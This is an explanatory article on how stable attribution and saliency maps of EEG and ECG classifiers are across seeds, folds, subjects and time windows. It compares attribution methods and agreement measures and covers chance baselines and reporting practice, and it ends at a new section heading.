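# Stability of saliency and attribution maps for time-series classifiers across folds, subjects and time windows

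## What is a stable attribution map of a time series?

A time-series classifier assigns a stretch of recorded signal to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the work on explaining such classifiers concerns the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity from the body surface. An attribution map gives each channel and time point of the recording a score for how much that value contributed to the classifier's output. Researchers use these maps to infer when and where a signal carries information. A map is stable if it stays much the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the random starting point of training.

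The classifier's input, or window, is a table of numbers with C rows, one per channel, and T columns, one per time point. *EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon and colleagues, 2016) tested a small neural network on several datasets of such windows. In one, 15 people watched photographs at two per second and pressed a button whenever they saw a target, meaning a vehicle or a person. Each input covers the second after a picture appears, with 64 electrodes and 128 samples a second, so it holds 8,192 numbers. The network has to decide whether the picture contained a target. A rare target usually evokes the P300, a positive wave over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears.

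Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on data like these, computes an attribution map, finds a peak at 300 ms and writes that the classifier relies on activity 300 ms after the stimulus. How well the map supports that claim depends on how the researcher obtained the scores and on whether the peak would still appear at 300 ms if the researcher repeated everything slightly differently.

### From one output to thousands of scores

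The classifier returns one number per class, $S_c(x)$, but the map needs 8,192 numbers, one for each input value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this problem is underdetermined, because one prediction must be divided among as many unknowns as there are inputs, which can be done in infinitely many ways. Every method therefore needs its own definition of "contribution".

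*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes a saliency map by taking the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value, $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$. This is the strict meaning of "saliency map", although many papers use the name for any attribution map. The absolute derivative measures how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in that input value. Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$, keeps the derivative's sign and multiplies by the input value. In a linear classifier, this product is exactly the term that the input adds to the class score.

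Derivatives fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, even though the step from 0 to 2 changed the output completely. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input:

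$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, $x$ now gets a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. However, the user has to choose the baseline $x'$, and the usual choice is all zeros, which no real scalp recording contains throughout.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, each unit dividing its share among the units that feed it in proportion to what they supplied. Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*, brought the method to EEG with the rule

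$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, r_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$. DeepLIFT, a close relative, does the same with differences from a baseline. Some of these methods are nearer to one another than their names suggest. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a common variant of LRP coincides with gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

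Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced it for images, covering part of the input and measuring how far the class score falls. In the notation of *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), this drop is $f(x) - f(x \odot (1-m_i))$, where $m_i$ marks the patch to blank out. The result depends on the patch size. In an image that Ancona and colleagues tried, only the bigger patches singled out the main subject.

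There is a further trouble with removing one thing at a time. If two neighbouring electrodes carry the same wave, blanking either of them alone may change nothing, and both get a score near zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging the effect of adding input $i$ over all sets $S$ of the other inputs. For $M$ inputs, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write

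$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output to expect when only the values in $S$ are known. The number of sets doubles with every input, so practical versions approximate the sum. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME belongs to the same family. LIME switches pieces of the input on and off (for EEG, say, 100 ms stretches of one channel), notes the outputs, and fits a linear model to them in which the versions closest to the original count most. The fitted coefficients are the scores.

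### Profiles, and what happens to the signs

A map of 8,192 scores is hard to read, so most EEG papers summarize it by averaging. If $R_{ij}$ is the score of channel $i$ at time $j$, the temporal profile is the average over channels, $\frac{1}{C}\sum_i R_{ij}$, and the channel profile is the average over time, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_j R_{ij}$. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) computes these profiles for networks that classify imagined movements as left-hand or right-hand, then averages them over trials and people. In one network, the temporal profile peaked 0.19 seconds after the visual cue, at a time point with 0.62% of the total attribution. The window had 1,000 time points, so an even spread would give each 0.1%. A peak can therefore be about six times the even share while more than 99% of the attribution lies at other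 time points.

The channel and time profiles together do not determine the map. Suppose a frontal electrode matters at 100 ms and a parietal electrode matters equally at 300 ms. Swapping the two times changes neither profile, but only the original map resembles a P300.

Summarizing a map can also discard the signs of its scores. In the maps of Sturm and colleagues, when the network has confidently chosen "right hand", a positive score marks evidence for that class and a negative score marks evidence against it. Taking absolute values erases this difference, which is why Ancona and colleagues left the original saliency map out of their comparison. But if the signs are kept, opposite scores can cancel. If a parietal electrode scores +4 at 300 ms and a frontal one scores −4, their average is zero and the temporal profile shows nothing at that moment. With absolute values the average is 4, but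 noise that fluctuates around zero no longer cancels either, so every irrelevant time point gets a score above zero. Two people can also get different profiles from the same maps if one takes absolute values before averaging and the other takes them after.

### Folds by trial and folds by subject

Researchers use cross-validation to test how well a classifier does on new data. They divide the data into parts called folds, hold out each fold in turn and train a new model on the rest. Each fold therefore has its own model and maps.

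The data can be split within each person's trials. Lawhern and colleagues cut every participant's recording into four blocks, trained on two, used one to decide when to stop training and tested on the last. Whole blocks are safer than shuffled trials because neighbouring trials share slow drifts that a model could exploit. The data can also be split between people. For the target-picture data, the same group randomly drew one test subject and four validation subjects, trained on the remaining ten, and repeated the draw 30 times. Trocellier and colleagues used leave-one-subject-out, in which each person is the test set once.

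It is easy to overrate agreement between maps from leave-one-subject-out folds. One dataset in the study of imagined movement had 85 usable participants, so each fold could draw its training data from 84 people, and any two folds had 83 of them in common. Models trained on almost the same data should give similar maps, so their agreement does not amount to 85 independent confirmations. These folds also change both the training data and the person whose trials go into the map. Running all the models on the same trials isolates the effect of the training data, but most of those models had the trials in their training set.

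### Three readings of "300 ms"

The sentence about activity at 300 ms can be a claim about stability, meaning that the peak reappears when someone repeats the training. Checking this requires only a set of maps and a measure of their agreement, such as correlation.

It can also be a claim about faithfulness, that this classifier uses those values. The usual check is to alter the values and see how the output changes. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* reports such checks for seven attribution methods on two networks and three EEG datasets. Short patches of signal were set to zero, and the attribution inside each patch was correlated with the resulting change in output. The median correlations ranged from 0.4 to 1 for gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, but were mostly around zero for the plain saliency map, no better than for random scores.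 Even a good method can fail on a single trial. One map ranked the electrode CP3 highest, but deleting CP3 raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.6 to 0.98. These tests also have a weakness, because a recording with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that distinguishes between artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

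Most readers of a neuroscience paper will take the sentence as a claim about physiology, that the brain produces a P300 at 300 ms which distinguishes targets from other pictures. But participants in the target-picture experiment pressed a button on targets, so those trials contain movement-related activity as well as the P300. Lawhern and colleagues examined a network with four spatial filters (weighted combinations of electrodes). One filter resembled the P300, with a rise in slow activity at about 350 ms; another showed a rise at about 500 ms together with activity over the left motor cortex. In the one fold they examined, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the network ranks a random target above a random non-target) was 0.905 with all filters, 0.864 with only the P300-like filter and 0.797 with only the motor-looking one. Either process can distinguish targets from non-targets,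 so even a perfectly faithful map would not show which of them a peak reflects.

Agreement with textbook physiology is useful but limited evidence for an attribution map. In another of their datasets, a spelling device gave people correct or wrong feedback. Earlier work had put the positive peak of the brain's response at about 325 ms after correct feedback and 475 ms after wrong feedback, and the DeepLIFT scores shifted with the peak. This shift is better evidence than a single peak at the expected time, though the published maps cover three trials of each kind from one test subject. Whether a map matches the expected anatomy also depends partly on the network being explained. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares class-averaged maps from six EEG networks. On one task, most of the maps concentrated on electrodes at the back of the head, but two were diffuse.

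An attribution that is more faithful to the model can even be less accurate about the signal. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with Shapley values, which need a rule for filling in inputs treated as unknown. An input the model never uses scores zero if the rule ignores correlations, but it can get a nonzero score if the rule respects them and the input is correlated with one the model uses. In a linear model predicting deaths among some 25,000 people, body mass index was not an input, yet it got a nonzero score under the second rule, though not under the first. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes were causal, using the second rule found more of the causal genes.

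The difference between being true to the model and being true to the data matters for EEG because neighbouring electrodes record much the same wave. A map true to the model may give all the credit to the one electrode that the model happened to favour in training, while a map true to the data spreads the credit over the region. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) is an extreme case of the data-based approach, estimating attributions from data and predictions without access to the model. Being true to the data is still not the same as being true to the physiology, because the data also include the button press.

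### What can vary, and what a change would mean

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), a paper on images, treats it as known that maps vary with these choices. Changing the seed changes nothing about the participant, so no claim about physiology may depend on it. Two differing maps can still both be faithful, because one network may rely on the P300 and another on the button press. It is a mistake to read either map as a picture of the brain. A difference between maps has to be the attribution method's fault only when the two networks give the same output for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP and DeepLIFT can produce such differences.

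The choice of seed can have a large effect even on plain accuracy. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) reports five seeds for each of five network designs on 16 people. With EEGNet, average accuracy was near chance, at 20%, but accuracy for a typical participant differed by 8.4 percentage points between the worst seed and the best. The study treats seeds as technical replicates and participants as the units of inference, so five maps from each of 16 people count as 16 observations, not 80.

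When training folds come from the same population, changing the fold is much like changing the random seed, because the physiology should stay the same. If the attribution map changes anyway, there may be too little data, or a few unusual people may alter what the model learns when they are in the training set.

Across test trials, by contrast, maps should differ, because the brain's response arrives a little earlier on some trials than on others. *Assessing the influence of latency variability on EEG classifiers* concludes that neural networks do pick up such shifts. If the P300 comes at 280 ms on one trial and 340 ms on the next, a good map moves with it, so requiring identical single-trial maps penalises the correct ones. However, noise also moves the map, and one trial is not enough to tell whether noise or a change in latency caused the shift.

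Differences between subjects may be real. Liu and Beyette (2026) use them in *Overcoming subject variability in P300 decoding based on quantification by deep learning*, where a network identifies whose recording a trial comes from and the more distinctive trials go to a model for that person. So a peak at 300 ms in one participant and 380 ms in another could both be right. But if each participant also has a separately trained model, some of the gap comes from seed variation, and only the part that exceeds what retraining alone produces can count as individual. *RECTOR* (2026) makes this comparison for the way a network groups electrodes into regions. The groupings varied least across seeds, slightly more across recording sessions of one person and most across people. Ideally, attribution maps would show the same order.

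If the attribution map changes between two sessions with the same person, the map alone cannot show why. The electrode cap may sit a centimetre further back, which is a nuisance, or the person may have practised the task for a month, which may be what the study is about.

Maps from windows with different start times have to be aligned by time since the event before they are compared. At 128 samples a second, 300 ms after the stimulus is about the 38th sample of a window that starts at the stimulus, and about the 26th if the window starts 100 ms later. Once the maps are aligned, the score at 300 ms should stay the same unless moving the window has changed the information available to the classifier. When Trocellier and colleagues started the window half a second later, so that it no longer contained the onset of the cue, the retrained network's attribution spread over the whole trial, which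 reflected a true difference between the two models. This comparison assumes time-locked windows, which start at a fixed delay from an event. If an ECG window can start anywhere in the heartbeat, the 38th sample has no constant meaning, and averaging unaligned maps blurs the result however good each map is.

When only the attribution method changes, the person, the data and the model stay the same, so any change in the map comes from the definition of a contribution or from an approximation in computing it. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley value assigns half to each. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer to the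 other. A peak at 300 ms that appears under only one of these definitions may still be worth reporting, as long as the researcher states which definition was used.

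## How is agreement between maps measured?

Suppose two networks differ only in their random seed. A researcher runs both on the same trial and reduces each attribution map to a temporal profile of T = 250 scores, $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and $b_1,\dots,b_T$. At least six measures can quantify how well the profiles agree, and their values for a single pair can range from 0.2 to 1. Some also give high scores to unrelated profiles, so a score means little unless the researcher knows what unrelated maps would score.

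### Correlating scores and ranks

The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1, when one map is an inverted copy of the other, to 1, when the two have identical shapes. Multiplying a map by a positive number or adding a constant leaves r unchanged, so r cannot show that one network's attributions are twice as large as the other's. A few large values can also dominate r, so two maps with the same spike at the edge of the window can correlate strongly while disagreeing everywhere else.

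Pearson correlation compares each time point only with the same time point in the other map. Two bell-shaped peaks 60 ms apart in an otherwise flat one-second window correlate at 0.63 if each has a standard deviation of 50 ms, but at only 0.04 if it is 20 ms. Dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis before comparing two curves, tolerates such shifts. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai et al., 2022) uses it to compare maps of different trials from the same class, and assumes that the important features always come in the same order. Dynamic time warping makes sense for a brain response that arrives late on some trials, but a measure that ignores a 60 ms shift cannot test a claim that the peak is at 300 ms.

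Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and computes r on the ranks. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of time points and counts the pairs that both maps put in the same order ($n_c$) and those they put in opposite orders ($n_d$):

$$\tau = \frac{n_c-n_d}{T(T-1)/2}.$$

Spearman correlation and Kendall's τ both run from −1 to 1, and a single spike can't dominate either. But the order of the irrelevant points counts as much as the order of the important ones. Suppose two maps have the same 25 highest points in the same order, and the other 225 points are noise. Spearman correlation is then about 0.27 and Kendall's τ about 0.19, although the maps agree perfectly on the important points.

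Spearman and Kendall values are not interchangeable. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) ranks features by their Shapley values in each of five folds. On three datasets, agreement between the rankings was 0.84 to 0.94 by Spearman but 0.70 to 0.83 by Kendall. For a subset of 7 to 12 features, Spearman fell to between 0.57 and 0.66, partly because similar features swapped ranks. A channel profile from a 12-lead ECG also has only 12 ranks to compare.

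### Overlap of the highest points

If only the peak matters, a researcher can take the k highest points of each map, as sets A and B, and measure how far the sets overlap. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) names the Jaccard index and Kuncheva's index as the most widely accepted measures. The Jaccard index is the number of shared points divided by the number of points in either set, and it runs from 0 to 1:

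$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

With T = 250 and k = 25, each top point of one random map has a one-in-ten chance of being a top point of the other. On average, the two maps share 2.5 of their 47.5 distinct top points, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.05. This chance level rises with k, reaching about 0.33 at k = 125.

Kuncheva's index subtracts the overlap expected by chance. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) gives it as

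$$I = \frac{|A\cap B|\,T-k^2}{k(T-k)},$$

with a range from −1 to 1. Random selection gives 0 on average for any k, and 10 shared points out of 25 give 0.33. Individual random pairs vary around the average, of course: about 2.6% of them share six points or more.

Top-k overlap ignores the order within the top group and everything outside it. It also counts near matches as misses. If one map's top three samples are 37 to 39 and the other's are 40 to 42, the overlap is zero, though at 128 samples a second the peaks are only 23 ms apart. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) addresses the same problem in other data by giving credit for different but highly similar features. For a time series, this could mean accepting matches within, say, 25 ms. Looser matching also raises the overlap between random maps, so the researcher must recalculate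 the chance level.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from studies in which several raters score the same patients. Here the time points take the place of the patients and the networks take the place of the raters. In the model that *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* describes, the score of time point i in the map of network j is

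$$x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij},$$

where $s_i$ belongs to the time point, $r_j$ is a constant offset of the network and $e_{ij}$ is what remains. The form known as ICC(2,1) is the share of the total variance that comes from the time points:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

The true intraclass correlation (ICC) lies between 0 and 1, although estimates can fall below zero. The consistency version leaves out $\sigma_r^2$ and so ignores offsets between raters. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both versions, because a consistency value above the agreement value reveals a systematic difference between raters. According to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, the ICC has ten forms, some of which describe the average of several measurements rather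 than a single one. A result such as "ICC = 0.8" is therefore incomplete unless it names the form used.

Unlike Pearson correlation, the ICC responds to scale. If one map is exactly twice the other, r is 1 but the consistency ICC is 0.8. Whether this is an advantage depends on the claim. Integrated gradients add up to the change in the class score, so a more confident network has larger attributions everywhere, and a researcher who cares only about when the peak occurs would not want to count that as disagreement. The ICC also depends on how much the profile varies over time. Two nearly flat profiles can get a low ICC even if they differ by tiny amounts, because the variance between time points is also tiny.

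### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Many papers test stability without retraining anything. They add a little noise to the recording and compute the map again with the same network. Löffler and colleagues use maximum sensitivity, here for a recording x with map R(x):

$$\max_{\|\hat x-x\|\le \varepsilon}\ \|R(\hat x)-R(x)\|.$$

They average this over the trials and reverse the sign so that a higher score is better. Without the reversal, the measure starts at zero and has no upper limit. A computer can try only a sample of the possible changes, so the largest difference it finds may be smaller than the true maximum.

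The difference between two maps is in the units of the maps, so comparing it across attribution methods can mislead. In *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations*, Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2022) defined four such measures for physiological recordings, using either the average or the maximum change in the map after perturbing the earlier or later half of the input. Integrated gradients and LIME appeared less sensitive than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Fouladgar and colleagues note that this may only be because the first two methods produce smaller numbers. Dividing each difference by the size of the original map would remove that ambiguity.

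A map can also be stable under noise but change when the network is retrained with a different seed. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the remaining life of aircraft engines from 30-cycle windows of sensor readings. Adding noise equal to 5% of each sensor's standard deviation hardly changed the maps, with Spearman correlations of about 0.98. When the same network was trained with two different seeds, the correlations between maps were only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Two seeds and 40 engines are enough to show that a noise test can't replace a retraining test, but not to establish how large the difference usually is.

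### MeGe and ReCo

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, proposed two measures for networks trained on different folds, and tested them on images. They divide the data into five folds and train five networks, each without one fold. For an image in fold i, they compare the map from network i, which never saw that image in training, with the maps from the other four networks, which did. Each comparison gives a distance

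$$\delta = 1-|\rho|,$$

where ρ is the Spearman correlation.

Mean generalizability, or MeGe, uses the comparisons in which both networks classified the image correctly:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1+\bar\delta}.$$

Identical maps give a MeGe of 1. Completely uncorrelated maps give 0.5, the lowest possible score because the distance can never exceed 1, so a MeGe of 0.55 is poor. The published tables contain values as low as 0.36, so the calculation behind them must have differed from the description, which makes those values unsuitable as benchmarks.

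The absolute value in δ is a more serious problem for EEG. It makes a map and its exact negative count as identical, so evidence for "left hand" can match evidence for "right hand" at the same electrode. For signed attributions, $1-\rho$ is the better measure.

Relative consistency, or ReCo, adds the comparisons in which exactly one of the two networks was right. If the networks disagree about the class, their maps should differ more than when both are correct. ReCo looks for a threshold γ that separates the small distances of agreeing pairs from the large distances of disagreeing pairs:

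$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\,[\mathrm{TPR}(\gamma)+\mathrm{TNR}(\gamma)-1].$$

ReCo is TPR + TNR − 1, and it equals 1 when a distance threshold perfectly separates agreeing pairs from disagreeing ones. TPR normally means the share of agreeing pairs that fall below the threshold, and TNR the share of disagreeing pairs above it. Fel and colleagues instead define TPR as the share of pairs below the threshold that agree, and TNR as the share of pairs above it that disagree. This makes the measure fragile. For example, if 80 agreeing and 20 disagreeing pairs have random distances, there is a one-in-five chance that the largest distance belongs to a disagreeing pair. In that case, a threshold just below it gives 80/99 + 1 − 1, or 0.81, whereas the usual definitions give 0.05. ReCo is a useful idea, but it should be calculated with the usual definitions.

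Both measures also depend on accuracy. If two EEG networks each classify 70% of trials correctly and their errors are independent, MeGe uses 49% of the trials, ReCo adds 42%, and both leave out the 9% that both networks get wrong.

### Why folds overstate independence

In K-fold cross-validation, each network trains on K − 1 folds, and any two networks have K − 2 of those folds in common. They therefore share (K − 2)/(K − 1) of their training data, which is 75% with five folds and 89% with ten. Because of this overlap, moving from five folds to ten can by itself raise the agreement between maps. Leave-one-subject-out is the extreme case, since each subject is a fold. Ten folds also give 45 pairs of maps, but each network appears in nine of those pairs, so the average agreement is far less certain than an average of 45 independent results.

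Using the same seed in every fold adds another source of agreement. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select features related to heat stress in coral, holding out each of 13 samples in turn and repeating the analysis with 20 seeds. On a chance-corrected scale where 0 is random selection, the selected features agreed at 0.13 to 0.30 between folds with the same seed, but only at 0.00 to 0.06 between seeds in the same fold. The selections mostly reflected the networks' initial weights, which varying only the folds would not have revealed. Thirteen samples is an extreme case, but the problem is easy to address by using a different seed for each fold or varying folds and seeds separately.

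To estimate how well maps from separate datasets would agree, a researcher can split the participants into two halves and train one network on each, so that the training sets share no participants. Each network then has only half the data, which may make its map less stable than the final model's. The result is therefore likely to underestimate agreement, whereas ordinary folds overestimate it.

### Separability of attribution scores

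All the measures so far compare whole maps. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, look instead at whether the ranking within a map is firm. LIME and sampled Shapley values use random numbers, so they give slightly different scores each time, even for the same network and input. Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times per input and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. For two features with distributions p and q, the separability is

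$$d(p,q) = 1-\frac{\int \min(p(u),q(u))\,du}{\int \max(p(u),q(u))\,du},$$

which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. They then rank the features by average score and go down the list for as long as each feature is separated from the next by at least 0.9. The number of features they reach is the k-stability. For two normal distributions of equal width, a separability of 0.9 means that the averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

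This standard is demanding for time series, which Conti and colleagues left to future work. Neighbouring samples usually have almost the same score, so the ranking may break down at the second sample even if the peak never moves. Averaging the scores over 50 ms segments first would help, and a variant in the same paper that compares a top group with everything outside it might help too. In data on customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features formed a separable group for about 60% of inputs, but its top four for only about 30%.

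As Conti and colleagues applied it, k-stability measures only the randomness of the attribution method. A deterministic method gets the highest score as long as its values differ from one another, even if they are arbitrary. The distributions could also come from 50 retrained networks, in which case k-stability would measure stability across seeds.

### What unrelated maps score

For 250 independent time points, 95% of chance correlations lie between about −0.12 and 0.12, according to the standard formula in *Assessing time series correlation significance*. The paper also warns that the formula gives too narrow a range when successive samples depend on one another. In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) correlated the resting activity of a brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in a different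 person. They should have found about six false alarms at the 5% level, but the standard formula gave 40. Their correction for dependence between samples reduced this to three.

Attribution profiles are often smooth, especially after deliberate smoothing. A 31-sample moving average leaves about eight non-overlapping stretches in a 250-sample profile. If these were eight independent points, chance correlations between two profiles would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.38, so values around ±0.4 would be common.

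Counting stretches is a little too pessimistic. An older formula that Afyouni and colleagues review gives the effective number of points as

$$\hat T = \frac{T}{1+2\sum_{l=1}^{T-1}\frac{T-l}{T}\,\rho_a(l)\,\rho_b(l)},$$

where $\rho_a(l)$ is the correlation of profile a with itself l samples later. For pure noise after a 31-sample moving average, $\rho(l)$ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 31 samples. The effective number is then about 12, and chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.28. Roughly one unrelated pair in six would still correlate beyond ±0.4, and the 95% range would be about ±0.55.

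Smoothness also makes the chance calculation for top-k overlap unreliable, because the highest points come in blocks. If each map's top 25 points form one block at a random place, two maps share 13 or more points about 11% of the time, compared with about one in a hundred million if the points are scattered. The average overlap is nearly the same in both cases, so Kuncheva's correction, which uses only the average, does not fix the problem.

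### Building a null distribution

To estimate the chance level of agreement, the comparison maps have to be as smooth as the real ones. Repeatedly shuffling the time points of one map and recomputing the agreement destroys this smoothness, which makes chance agreement look much rarer than it is. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) deliberately uses this kind of shuffling to demonstrate the problem.

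Sliding one profile along the other can test whether the two are independent. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, and Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently proposed the same procedure. It cuts m samples from each end of profile a, slides profile b past it from −m to m samples, and computes the correlation at every position. B is the number of positions, including zero shift, at which the correlation is at least as high as at zero shift. The test rejects independence at the 5% level if $B/(m+1)$ is at most 0.05. The divisor is m + 1 because neighbouring shifts are so alike that dividing by all 2m + 1 positions could double the false alarm rate. With 19 shifts each way, the test rejects independence only if zero shift gives the single highest correlation. When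 Harris simulated this for series of length 300, the test rejected independence in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and 869 of 1,000 related ones.

The test's guarantee requires at least one of the series to be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, but a time-locked profile may be quiet before the stimulus and peak after it. The test can also be too strict. If two networks have peaks one sample apart, the best match is not at zero shift, and with m = 19 the test fails to detect the agreement. Shifting the profile circularly keeps its full length but joins the end of the window to the beginning, creating a jump that the original map did not have.

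When there are many trials, Yuan and Shou point to a simpler comparison, which is to correlate network A's map of trial 1 with network B's map of trial 2. If these maps agree as closely as the two networks' maps of the same trial, then the networks' maps share only a general shape, perhaps a response at a fixed delay or an artefact at the window's edge, and nothing specific to the trial.

Rearranging finished maps cannot show whether their common shape is related to the classes. Suppose both networks give high scores to the start of the window because of how their filters treat the edge. The maps will match best at zero shift and pass the time-shift test. To rule this out, the researcher has to train networks on shuffled labels, with the same architecture, seeds and number of training steps, and compare their maps on the same test trials. If agreement is 0.5 for these maps and 0.6 for maps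 from networks trained on the true labels, most of the agreement can arise without information about the classes.

Labels should be shuffled only within each person's recording, since shuffling across people also destroys the differences between them. Shuffling once before dividing the data into folds gives networks the same false labels wherever their training sets overlap, so the null distribution accounts for that overlap. Each shuffle yields one number, the average agreement over all pairs of networks. If B of N shuffles yield an average at least as high as the real networks' average, the p-value is $(B+1)/(N+1)$. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles, which means training 95 extra networks with five folds. That takes a lot of computation for a large model but not for a small one such as EEGNet.

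### How processing changes the score

Smoothing can greatly increase the correlation between two maps. For example, two maps that share a broad pattern, each with independent noise of nine times the pattern's variance, correlate at 0.10. A 31-sample moving average cuts the noise variance by a factor of 31 and, if the pattern is broad enough to survive intact, raises the correlation to 0.78. This increase reflects the shared pattern, but smoothing also widens the range of correlations expected by chance from ±0.12 to about ±0.55. Comparing 0.78 with the chance range for unsmoothed maps would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

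Taking absolute values turns a correlation of −1 between opposite maps into 1. It can also make maps that multiply the gradient by the input correlate when their gradients are unrelated, because both maps contain the same recording. If the recording and the two gradients are independent normal noise, the signed maps are uncorrelated, but their absolute values correlate at about 0.39. Fel and colleagues define gradient times input as the input multiplied by the absolute gradient, and maps defined this way correlate at 0.64 under the same assumptions. In their ImageNet experiment, MeGe was 0.50 for gradient times input and 0.40 for the plain saliency map. They attribute the higher score to the input rather than to better agreement between the networks.

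Normalising each map by its own maximum leaves Pearson, Spearman and top-k overlap unchanged for a single pair of maps, but changes the ICC and any distance between maps. Standardising each channel separately changes even the correlations, because it gives channels with small attributions the same weight as channels with large ones. Normalising before averaging over trials also changes the average, because trials with large attributions no longer count for more.

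### What a report of stability must specify

A report should first state what changed between the maps and what stayed the same. *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds saliency correlations in recordings of the brain's magnetic field that are above 0.95 for networks that rescale each input and below 0.6 for networks that do not. These correlations are between validation and test data, so they do not measure how the maps would change with a new random seed.

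Changing two things at once can also mislead. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when both the seed and the test set varied, but only 23% did when the test set was fixed. A report of agreement should therefore state which trials the maps were computed from, whether any of the networks had trained on them, and whether it excludes trials that the networks misclassified.

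A report of agreement between maps should give the attribution method and its baseline, the class whose score the map explains, and every processing step in order, including whether averaging came before or after the comparison. It should name the measure and give its settings, such as k for top-k overlap, the form of the ICC or the size of the input noise. It should also give the numbers of people, seeds and folds, the accuracy of the networks, the spread of agreement scores across people, and the score for a suitable null. For example, an invented study might report that it trained networks from ten seeds on one training set and compared their maps on all held-out trials from 16 people. The maps were signed integrated gradients for the target class with a zero baseline, averaged over channels without smoothing. The median Pearson correlation between seeds was 0.55, with a range of 0.20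 to 0.80 across people, compared with 0.30 for networks trained on shuffled labels.

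## Do maps survive retraining?

Retraining a network on the same recordings with a new random seed usually produces an attribution map that resembles the old one but doesn't match it. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (*Signal or noise?*, 2026) measured the resemblance for ECGs, using ten seeds for each of nine diagnoses. For most attribution methods, maps of the same heartbeat from different seeds had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65.

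### Ninety networks and one set of heartbeats

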